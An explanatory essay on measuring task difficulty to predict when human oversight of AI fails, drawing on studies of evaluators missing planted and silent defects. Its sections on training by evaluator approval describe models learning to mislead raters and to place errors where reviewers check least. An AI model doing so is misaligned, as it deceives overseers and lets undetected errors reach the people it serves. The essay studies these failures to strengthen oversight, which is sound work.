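# Which measure of task difficulty predicts where human oversight of AI will fail

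## Human oversight, how it fails, and what a measure of difficulty is for

Human oversight of AI means people judging what an AI system produces, alone or with tools, and then accepting, rejecting or correcting it. Whoever does the judging is the evaluator, which is usually a person but can also be a second AI model. Oversight happens both while a system is being trained and after it is put to use. Evaluators make mistakes in both settings, and they make more on some tasks than on others. A measure of task difficulty that predicted where oversight will fail would be useful, and there are several candidates.

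In training, evaluators' verdicts shape the system itself. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare or score a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters approved. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that even methods in which an AI does much of the rating ultimately depend on human judgement. If raters reward answers that look good but aren't, the model learns to give such answers to everyone.

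Once an AI system is in use, oversight mostly means that a person reviews its work before accepting it. A programmer reads a code change before adding it to the product, or an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) asks permission before it deletes a file. The EU AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring that people be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. In practice, much of this falls to ordinary users, who see so many permission prompts that they stop reading them.

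Some AI-written work is never reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting acceptance) that AI agents had written for public software projects. About 61% received no review, and AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest. In projects with data on both human and AI contributions, 29% of AI-written changes went unreviewed, compared with 35% of human ones, so the lack of review is partly a habit of the projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were reviewed less often than people's, but that the rate was rising. Projects that merged agents' changes without review did so for 69% of changes to tests and only 25% of bug fixes, so they seem to have been prioritizing which changes to review.

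### Why checking falls behind

The usual statement of the problem comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) plots task difficulty against AI progress. As models gain computing power and training, they can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same because human raters don't improve in the same way. Leike expected RLHF to start failing at about the point where the two lines cross. The talk's example is a model that writes an entire code base, which would be hard to evaluate because people already overlook plenty of bugs in code that other people wrote.

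Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, gives a working engineer's account of how oversight fails, focusing on speed. Code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Human reading speed hasn't changed, but an agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

The flat line in Leike's graph is a simplification, and most of the talk is about how to raise it. If a second model points to a suspected bug, a person only has to confirm it, which is easier than finding it. It is still unclear whether this works well enough. Shi and colleagues had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including factual claims, plans by AI agents and possibly deceptive answers, and took the most common verdict of three raters on each. These verdicts were right 62.5% of the time without help, and 61.7% and 64.5% of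 the time with two kinds of AI assistance. The raters came from an online pool of people who do AI-related tasks. Specialists with better tools might do better, but on this evidence AI assistance has hardly moved the line.

Leike's view of where the lines cross has also changed. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, said that people hired to judge chatbot answers could usually still tell good from bad, but that "eventually that won't be true anymore". In January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike still called the work "easy mode", because people could read and understand what models produced, but acknowledged little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for a good answer.

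### Three difficulties in one task

Leike's graph puts difficulty on a single axis, which can't represent everything the word covers. Consider the tax return of a self-employed plumber. A human needs a day to prepare it and spends most of that time sorting receipts. An AI might fill in the same form in two minutes and get it right nearly every time, or it might misread a faded receipt that any child could read. The difficulty of checking the finished return is a separate matter and varies by part. Anyone can confirm that a column adds up, but the evaluator has to know the rule to tell whether the van counts as a business expense. If the return leaves out a job that a customer paid for in cash, nothing on the form shows it. The evaluator would have to go back through the diary and the bank statements, which is most of the work of preparing the return again.

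The difficulty of a task for a human, its difficulty for an AI, and the difficulty for an evaluator of checking the result are separate quantities, and they can differ widely. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day and other physicists much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of under $3 each, so tasks that are hard for people were easy for the AI. An evaluator who already has the right number only has to compare it with the AI's answer. Without that number, the evaluator has to redo the calculation, and Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

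Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call tasks without clear criteria fuzzy, and note that some are easy to judge. People recognise a picture of a bus at a glance, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean that people judge them wrongly in a systematic way. Their main example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether an AI is safe. Such a conclusion may not take long to write, but an evaluator who spends ten times as long on it may still get it wrong if the whole field shares a mistaken assumption.

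### Three ways for oversight to fail

People usually think of oversight failure as accepting wrong work, such as when the plumber's accountant signs the return with the cash job missing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing coding agents whose work contained silent defects, meaning errors that leave the visible checks passing. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. Calculating it requires knowing the ground truth, the correct verdict on each output, independently of the evaluator.

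Evaluators also reject correct work, as when the accountant strikes out an unfamiliar but legal deduction. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the AI had been right. Automatic graders also reject correct answers, on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists rechecked 152 questions, from three collections, on which the grading had failed every attempt by one model. They attributed four of these failures to the model. One grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Some of the other 148 questions were badly posed, so not all of those failures were correct answers marked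 wrong. Rejecting correct answers penalizes a model for being right during training and makes AI look weaker than it is in tests.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. An evaluator who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Shi and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. On one set of unsafe plans by AI agents, unaided committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, and committees with AI assistance did so 81.2% or 84.9% of the time, depending on the method. The assisted committees missed more unsafe plans but rejected fewer safe ones. A single accuracy figure for safe and unsafe plans together would have hidden this trade-off.

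The remaining failure is a sound verdict that comes too late or costs too much. The accountant finds the missing job a week after the filing deadline, or charges more for the check than the plumber would have paid for the whole return. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, attributes part of the expense to the difficulty of knowing when to stop checking. People generally know when something they are making is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code-review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. That is a modest increase per review, but the number of reviews is growing.

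*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, goes further and argues that it is incoherent to expect both the full saving from automating analysis and full human judgement over that analysis, because real oversight uses the time and expertise the AI was supposed to free. That claim is too strong for work that is quick to check, such as the plumber's arithmetic, but about right for the missing cash job.

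The definition of failure therefore has to include the time and money evaluators can spend. Oversight fails on a kind of task when the miss rate within that budget is above a stated limit. The limit has to be stated because the acceptable miss rate varies by task. A team that accepts missing one error in three in draft marketing copy would not accept that rate for drug doses.

### The miss rate and the errors that get through

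A higher miss rate need not mean more danger, because the AI may also be making fewer errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI gets 40% of tax returns wrong and accountants miss 30% of the wrong ones. Then 12% of all returns go through with errors (0.40 × 0.30). A later AI gets only 5% wrong, but its errors are harder to see and the accountants miss 80% of them. Now 4% of all returns go through with errors (0.05 × 0.80), a third of the earlier share.

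| | Returns | Wrong | Miss rate | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI | 1,000 | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Later AI | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Later AI, four times the work | 4,000 | 200 | 80% | 160 |

The last row shows how the gain can disappear because people give a cheap and reliable AI more work. At four times the volume, more bad returns reach the tax office than before, even though each return is less likely to be bad.

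Training on evaluators' approval can by itself raise the miss rate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Of the earlier AI's 400 wrong returns, the accountants catch 280 and miss 120. If the developer trains on their verdicts until 250 of the 280 errors they catch are gone, 150 wrong returns remain, including the 120 they miss. The miss rate rises from 30% to 80%, even though the accountants are as good as before and the same number of wrong returns get through. Reviewers can also become worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues recall an old finding about automation, that operators who seldom need to step in lose the skill and awareness to do it well.

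Undetected errors cause the harm, so their number is what matters when deciding whether to use a system today. The miss rate shows how much protection the check would give if the AI got worse. If an unusual year raised the later AI's errors from 50 to 200 per thousand returns, accountants with an 80% miss rate would pass 160 of them, and accountants with a 30% miss rate would pass 60. A measure of how hard work is to check can at best forecast the miss rate. Forecasting undetected errors also requires knowing how often the AI is wrong.

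### The candidate measures and who wants them

Forecasters want to predict which kinds of work people will become unable to check, and roughly when. Developers have a more immediate need to decide which tasks require specialists or AI assistance to check. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing about work at Google DeepMind, say that people find it harder to verify outputs and give good feedback as AI takes on more complex tasks. Researchers who test AI assistance need tasks that are difficult enough for people to check. Leike, Wu and Yeh, writing for OpenAI in 2022, acknowledged that their task, judging summaries, took people only about ten minutes and so could not show the limits of the method.

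Regulators and the organisations that deploy AI have to decide which of its actions a person must check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes, and recommends matching human checks to the risk, reversibility and complexity of the action. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do without much attention to whether anyone can do it. A measure of difficulty that predicted where oversight fails would let regulators specify the tasks on which human approval is an effective check.

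The candidates are these:

- Completion time is how long a skilled human takes to do the task from scratch.
- The generation-verification gap is how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.
- Checking cost is the time, money and delay needed to reach a reliable verdict.
- Description length is the size of the shortest description of the output or the task, or some practical stand-in such as lines of code.
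- The expert disagreement rate is how often qualified evaluators give different verdicts on the same item.
- Perceived difficulty is how hard the task seems to the person doing the checking.
- The capability gap is the difference in ability between the AI and its overseer, on a common scale.

Only the generation-verification gap and checking cost refer directly to checking. Completion time measures how long the task takes to do, description length measures the size of an object, and the capability gap compares the two parties. Any of these three might still predict the miss rate if it rises and falls with how hard the result is to check. Finding out requires a statistical test on tasks where the evaluators' mistakes are known.

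## How to test whether a measure predicts oversight failure

The test needs AI outputs with errors that the experimenters know about and the evaluators don't, and a value of the candidate measure for each output. The evaluators judge the outputs with the time and tools they would have in practice, and the experimenters record which errors the evaluators catch. The experimenters then fit a regression of the chance of catching an error on the measure. If the measure predicts oversight failure, that chance falls steeply as measured difficulty rises.

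An evaluator either catches an error or doesn't, so the usual choice is logistic regression, which works with odds. If p is the probability of catching the error, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to 73% and −1 to 27%. For a measure in minutes, such as completion time, the formula is:

log-odds of detection = a − b × log10(minutes)

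The intercept, a, sets the overall level of detection, and the slope, b, is how far the log-odds of detection fall each time the minutes increase tenfold. In an invented example, a is 2 and b is 1 for one measure. A weaker measure might have the same midpoint, where detection is 50%, but a slope of only 0.27.

| Value of the measure | Detection with slope 1 | Detection with slope 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
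| 10 minutes | 73% | 57% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 minutes | 27% | 43% |

In a large enough experiment both slopes would be statistically significant, but only the steep one is much use. On the steep curve, detection drops below 70% at about 14 minutes, so a team that accepts a 30% miss rate can review shorter tasks as usual and send longer ones to specialists. On the shallow curve, detection drops below 70% at about four seconds, so practically every task would go to specialists. The shallow curve's midpoint is also more sensitive to small errors in measured detection. If true detection at 100 minutes were 55% instead of 50%, the midpoint would move to about 160 minutes on the steep curve and to about 550 on the shallow one.

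The experiment also has to include correct outputs, so that wrong rejections count too. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 AI models review code for computer hardware, using 114 pairs of modules, one working and one faulty. The models saw one module at a time. They accepted a faulty module 59 times and rejected a working one 325 times. Even a correct rejection can be luck, so it is safer to ask evaluators what the error is. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

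Verdicts on the same error aren't independent. If twenty people miss the same obscure bug, we learn mostly about that bug. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in manuscripts and estimated how several factors changed the odds that AI reviewers would detect them. It grouped the verdicts into 145 clusters, one per error, so that repeated verdicts on one error did not count as separate evidence.

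### Where the known errors come from

Experimenters have the most control when they plant the errors themselves. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

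Planting errors that make a useful test is difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but the errors in the first set were so basic that AI models found them easily. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as altering it, for example removing the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied the severity of its planted errors, which shows whether a reviewer catches only the blatant ones.

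Another approach uses the AI's own errors and recruits evaluators who know less than the experimenters. *Sandwiching* experiments use a model that is more able than the non-experts who oversee it but less able than the experts who judge how well the non-experts did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out this design and tried it on two sets of hard questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions outside their expertise on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually right, as real users do. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and concluded that its good results were probably due in part to participants knowing facts the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The design also needs experts who are better than the model,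 and they are getting hard to find in some fields.

Tasks whose answers a machine can check supply many natural errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and the ground truth came from running it on an average of 34 tests. However, these tasks need human oversight least, and a measure that works on them may not work on fuzzy tasks, where no such check exists.

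Automatic checks can also be wrong, and when misses are rare, a few bad labels can largely determine the result. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found that in six of them the "faulty" module worked and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs counted as missed, so Mahmud removed them from the main results.

### Planted errors and natural ones

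Mahmud also compared planted bugs with real ones that AI models had made while writing code, using the same 42 hardware designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, probably because each planted bug changed one visible thing, such as an operator, while the real ones were in code that a model had generated to look right.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues say that their planted bugs were harder for people because the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can trace faults in data systems to their cause, found no overlap between the categories of its planted faults and those of ten real incidents. GPT-5 located the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both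 sets, so planted errors may be better for comparing evaluators than for estimating how much they miss.

Planting errors can leave traces in the text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that an AI had inserted into papers and judged that 34% broke the flow. Some natural errors are also ones that nobody would think to plant. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an illustrative case in which a database query counts the sites in one state using the location column and returns 2. The query runs without an error and the arithmetic is right, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

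The difference between planted and natural errors matters more if it changes along the measure. If planted errors are easier to catch by the same amount everywhere, the estimate of a is too high but the slope is right, and the experiment can still rank the candidate measures. If the difference grows with the size of the task, planted errors also understate how steeply detection falls. This could happen because a planted bug in a long program is usually one altered line, whereas a natural error may be a mistaken plan that no single line reveals. It helps to include some natural errors, as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) does. Its five datasets mix flaws that models produced by themselves with flaws that models introduced on request, and experts checked the solutions.

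### Separating hard errors from weak evaluators

A simple regression on the measure treats all evaluators as equally good. If an accounting firm gives its difficult returns to senior staff, the records will make those returns look easier to check than they are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about test questions, arguing that an average failure rate does not account for how capable the models that failed were.

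Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates both things from the same results. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, every evaluator has an ability and every error has a difficulty, on one scale:

log-odds of detection = ability − difficulty

Say a junior accountant has an ability of 0 and a senior one an ability of 2. The junior has a 27% chance of catching an error of difficulty 1, and the senior has a 73% chance. The senior has only a 27% chance of catching an error of difficulty 3. If juniors check all the returns with the easier error and seniors check all those with the harder one, both errors have a miss rate of 73% in the firm's records. The model can separate the two difficulties only if some accountants check both kinds of return.

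A common extension multiplies the right-hand side by a number called the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this version to the answers of up to 192 AI models on eight safety tests and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the method to help find bad labels. If strong evaluators "fail" an item more often than weak ones, its label is suspect.

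The method needs many people. Tests of humans often have thousands of takers, but Wen and colleagues had 35 evaluators for one task and 10 for another. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the properties of each item well. It also applies the recommended check, which is to simulate results from the fitted model, refit the model to them and see whether this recovers the original values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that even their much larger sample gave unstable estimates until they added a statistical penalty on extreme values.

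The errors also have to cover the range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that a test can't reliably detect a change confined to a stretch of difficulty where it has no items, however often the test is repeated. An oversight experiment with many ten-minute tasks, many thousand-minute tasks and nothing between them could show that detection falls between those two lengths, but not where in that range it falls.

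### Tying difficulty to an outside scale

Difficulties from item response theory have no units, and forecasters want predictions in units such as minutes or lines of code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how to make the conversion. The paper studies the time horizon, a measure of AI ability published by the research organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the completion time of tasks that it has a 50% chance of doing successfully. The paper's general procedure first estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI from the pattern of successes, then regresses the difficulties on an outside measure, such as minutes or lines of code. Finally, it expresses each AI's ability as the value of that measure at which the AI would succeed half the time.

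For oversight, evaluators take the place of the AIs, and catching an error takes the place of completing a task. An evaluator's "horizon" would be the value of the measure at which they catch half the errors, or whatever share the stated limit requires. This is an extension of Nguyen and Fithian's procedure, and their data, which record AIs attempting software tasks, do not test it. The same is true of their checklist of five questions, given here with what each would mean for evaluators:

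1. Are the tasks representative of real ones? The outputs and errors have to resemble those that evaluators will meet at work, which is the main doubt about planted errors.
2. Do one ability and one difficulty describe the results well enough? An accountant who is quick with arithmetic but weak on tax law doesn't have a single ability. In Litvak's experiment the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so they were good at different things.
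3. Does the measure have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks, and can people measure it accurately? A minute is the same everywhere, but a hundred lines of code can be a lot of logic or a list of settings.
4. Does the measure predict difficulty? Nguyen and Fithian call this predictiveness.
5. Does the same step on the measure mean the same change in difficulty everywhere? They call this comparability.

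Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answers to the first three questions are yes and concentrate on predictiveness and comparability. They count a measure as predictive if it explains at least half of the variation in difficulty, which for a straight-line relationship means a correlation of at least about 0.71. To examine comparability, they replace the straight line with a flexible curve. The formula at the start of this section assumes comparability, since going from 10 to 100 minutes lowers the log-odds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Real data may not follow this pattern, and METR's data include a range of task lengths where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs.

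They also score each curve on groups of similar tasks that they left out when fitting it. Oversight experiments need the same precaution. If a curve is fitted to tax returns and scored on more tax returns, the score is little evidence of how well the curve predicts oversight failures on contracts.

### Automatic graders as a working case

An analysis of AI graders shows what results this method can produce, though no comparable analysis of human overseers has results as full. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), 17 small open-weight language models graded school science answers from two collections. Each model saw the question, a reference answer and a student's answer, and chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct". Experts had already labelled the answers,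 so Cong and colleagues could mark every grade as right or wrong.

They fitted a Rasch model with an added term that lets a grader be unusually good or bad at a particular question. When they simulated results from the fitted model and refitted it, they recovered the graders' abilities almost perfectly, and the new estimates of the answers' difficulties correlated at about 0.90 with the originals. When they split the graders randomly into two halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.79. This suggests that some answers are harder to grade whoever is grading, although 17 graders provide only a rough measure of that difficulty.

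Cong and colleagues sorted the answers by the graders' own mistakes, so the graders' accuracy was bound to fall steadily from the easiest fifth to the hardest. The differences between graders are more informative. On the second-hardest fifth of one collection, OpenChat-3.5 was still right 67% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B was almost never right.

Cong and colleagues then checked which features of an answer correlated with its difficulty, which is how one would test a candidate measure. Answer length was almost uncorrelated with difficulty (−0.01 and 0.05 in the two collections). The best predictor was how strongly the reference answer implied the student's answer (−0.30 and −0.26). It explains at most 9% of the variation, far below Nguyen and Fithian's yardstick, and requires a reference answer, which an overseer usually doesn't have. The best predictor that doesn't require one was how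 much an answer differed from other students' answers, with a correlation of 0.21 in both collections.

These texts were very short, so length may matter more for programs or reports. The analysis also treated all wrong labels as the same kind of mistake, so its difficulty estimates mix wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones. An oversight experiment would have to estimate difficulty separately for each kind of error.

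### What oversight adds to the test

A measure can pass all of these tests and still be useless for forecasting, because overseers need its value before anyone knows the right verdict. Difficulty estimated with item response theory fails this requirement, since the estimate exists only after many evaluators have judged an output whose ground truth is known. Candidate measures should instead be used to predict that estimate. Measures that require extra work, such as having a person do the task or asking several experts for verdicts, are possible on a sample but too expensive for every output.

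A measure also has to keep predicting oversight failure as AIs improve. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. Difficulty was defined by how often the models solved a problem. The judges recognised correct solutions more often on easy problems, but their success at rejecting wrong ones had no clear relation to difficulty. It depended much more on which model had made the error, and stronger models' errors were harder to detect. The judges were AIs that are now old, so the results may not hold for people or newer models.

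If people do behave the same way, a curve fitted to today's AI will overestimate how often people catch the next one's errors. In the invented example, if a new AI's errors are one unit harder to catch, detection on ten-minute tasks falls from 73% to 50% and the midpoint moves from 100 minutes to 10, even though the tasks are the same. Researchers can check for this by fitting the curve to outputs from older AIs and measuring how well it predicts detection on outputs from newer ones.

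Training on evaluators' approval can cause the same shift. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after such training on questions that it got wrong both times. In one version of the reading task, people's miss rate rose from 41% to 65%. Measures that depend only on the question, such as completion time, were the same before and after, so they could not have predicted the rise. A measure computed from the output could in principle reflect the change, but training can also make it less reliable. For example, if reviewers check short outputs less carefully, the model can learn to put its mistakes in short outputs. An experiment should therefore include outputs from before and after this training and check whether one curve fits both.

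## What human evaluators miss: perceived difficulty and visible errors

The experiments that directly count the errors people miss mostly use small tasks, such as short programs and multiple-choice questions. They yield two possible predictors. One is perceived difficulty, which a team can measure easily by asking the checkers. The other is error visibility, the chance that people's usual checks will reveal evidence of an error. Error visibility wasn't among the seven candidates listed earlier because it depends on the error and the check as well as the task.

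### Perceived difficulty in five kinds of question

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared perceived difficulty both with how often AI was wrong and with how often people noticed. They used five kinds of question, each with a simple stand-in for difficulty:

- Addition of numbers with up to 100 digits, where difficulty is the number of times a digit has to be carried.
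- Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, where difficulty is the number of letters.
- Geography questions that ask for the largest city within some distance of a named place, where difficulty is how obscure the place is.
- Multiple-choice science questions from basic to graduate level, where difficulty is people's own estimate.
- Transformations of text, such as shortening the talks in a conference agenda, where difficulty combines the length of the text with how much of it has to change.

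In a first survey, people said how hard they expected questions such as additions and anagrams to be. Zhou and colleagues chose proxies for difficulty that matched these expectations and used a logistic curve to convert them to a score from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage of average people expected to fail the question. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) scores 97.

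They then gave the questions to 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, including two versions of GPT-4. The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be hard, so perceived difficulty was a fair guide to where AI would fail. But the models also failed on some very easy questions, so a question that seemed easy was not necessarily safe to leave to AI. These error rates are now out of date, but the other half of the work concerns people, who change more slowly.

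In a second survey, participants saw the models' answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or an evasion, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer, was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. For geography, science and transformations, it was not rare at any level of difficulty, even on questions that seemed easy.

Participants also didn't reject answers more often as the questions got harder, even though the answers got worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 20 of 100 easy questions wrong and 60 of 100 hard ones, and that people reject 20 answers in each set. Even if every rejection is right, 40 of the 60 wrong answers to hard questions are accepted. Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that people could tell that a question was hard but made too little use of that knowledge. Most of the participants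 were not experts, and specialists might have used it better.

The two safe regions suggest that perceived difficulty leaves out how hard an answer is to check. The scale measures how hard it seems to produce an answer, and the two kinds of difficulty have no fixed relation. People expected 97% of others to fail at the "acknowledgements" anagram and 92% to fail at naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, so the two questions seem about equally hard. But anyone can check the anagram by comparing sixteen letters, while checking the city requires knowing which cities are that close to Toronto and how big they are.

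A person's own sense of being out of their depth might be a better warning than an average person's expectations, but it doesn't always stop them from accepting a wrong answer. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes CheckMate, a platform on which people work with a language model and rate each of its replies. Participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, worked on university-level proofs. Before starting each problem, they rated how confident they were of solving it alone. Some who had little confidence still rated a wrong reply as completely correct. The paper gives no miss rate, and its dataset of 261 exchanges from 25 entries is too small to show how common this was.

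People may not use difficulty much when deciding how far to trust an AI, either. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 with one failure to $0.21 with five. It was $0.23 when the failures were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The bids measured willingness to use the tool, not willingness to accept a particular wrong diagram, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight.

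### Confidence in the verdict

Perceived difficulty could also mean how hard the checking seemed to the evaluator. The usual proxy is the evaluator's confidence in the verdict, which several experiments have recorded along with whether the verdict was correct.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some engineers hope that people can review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs, because assertions are much shorter. The participants saw 26 working functions, each with either a right or a wrong assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. They accepted 74% of the right assertions but missed 51% of the wrong ones.

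The evaluators' confidence averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether an assertion was right or wrong and whether they accepted or rejected it. Sending the low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer would have caught hardly more misses than sending the same number at random.

The miss rate varied widely between functions. One function lists the elements that two lists share, without repeats. Its wrong assertion keeps repeats from the first list, so it fails when that list contains the same number twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it. For another function, 75% rejected the wrong assertion, which left out a requirement that the numbers be whole. Kaufman and colleagues found that the wrong assertions were slightly more complex than the right ones on a standard measure of code complexity, but neither complexity nor experience with Python or assertions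 explained the misses.

The main factor seemed to be whether people could compare the assertion with the function's description piece by piece. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five of the functions. On the easier ones, they matched each clause to a requirement and readily noticed missing clauses. The repeated-number assertion has every expected clause, and its mistake shows only when someone works through an example with a repeat.

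Specialists can miss errors at a similar rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors (51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives) and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The gap between the two error types is modest, but it would fit with visible errors being easier to catch, since a false claim appears on the page and an omission doesn't.

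### Silent defects in six small programs

*Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, provides the most detailed record of how people come to miss errors. Each participant did six short Python tasks, and the agent wrote one function for each task. Two of the functions were correct, two had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that let the checks pass. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic behaviour. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

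The 36 participants produced 71 usable attempts at functions with silent defects. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Where the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
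| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly everyone did at least a generic check, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to review its own work, so simple laziness explains few of the failures. In 34 of the 43 failures, the attempt produced no evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 attempts that did produce such evidence.

The published success rates slightly understate detection, because four participants recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects and noticed 45%. They were again usually confident when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

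The defects differed a great deal in how often people fixed them:

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member in only one class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min | 4.00 |
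| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Brings back duplicates that differ in capitals | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min | 4.50 |

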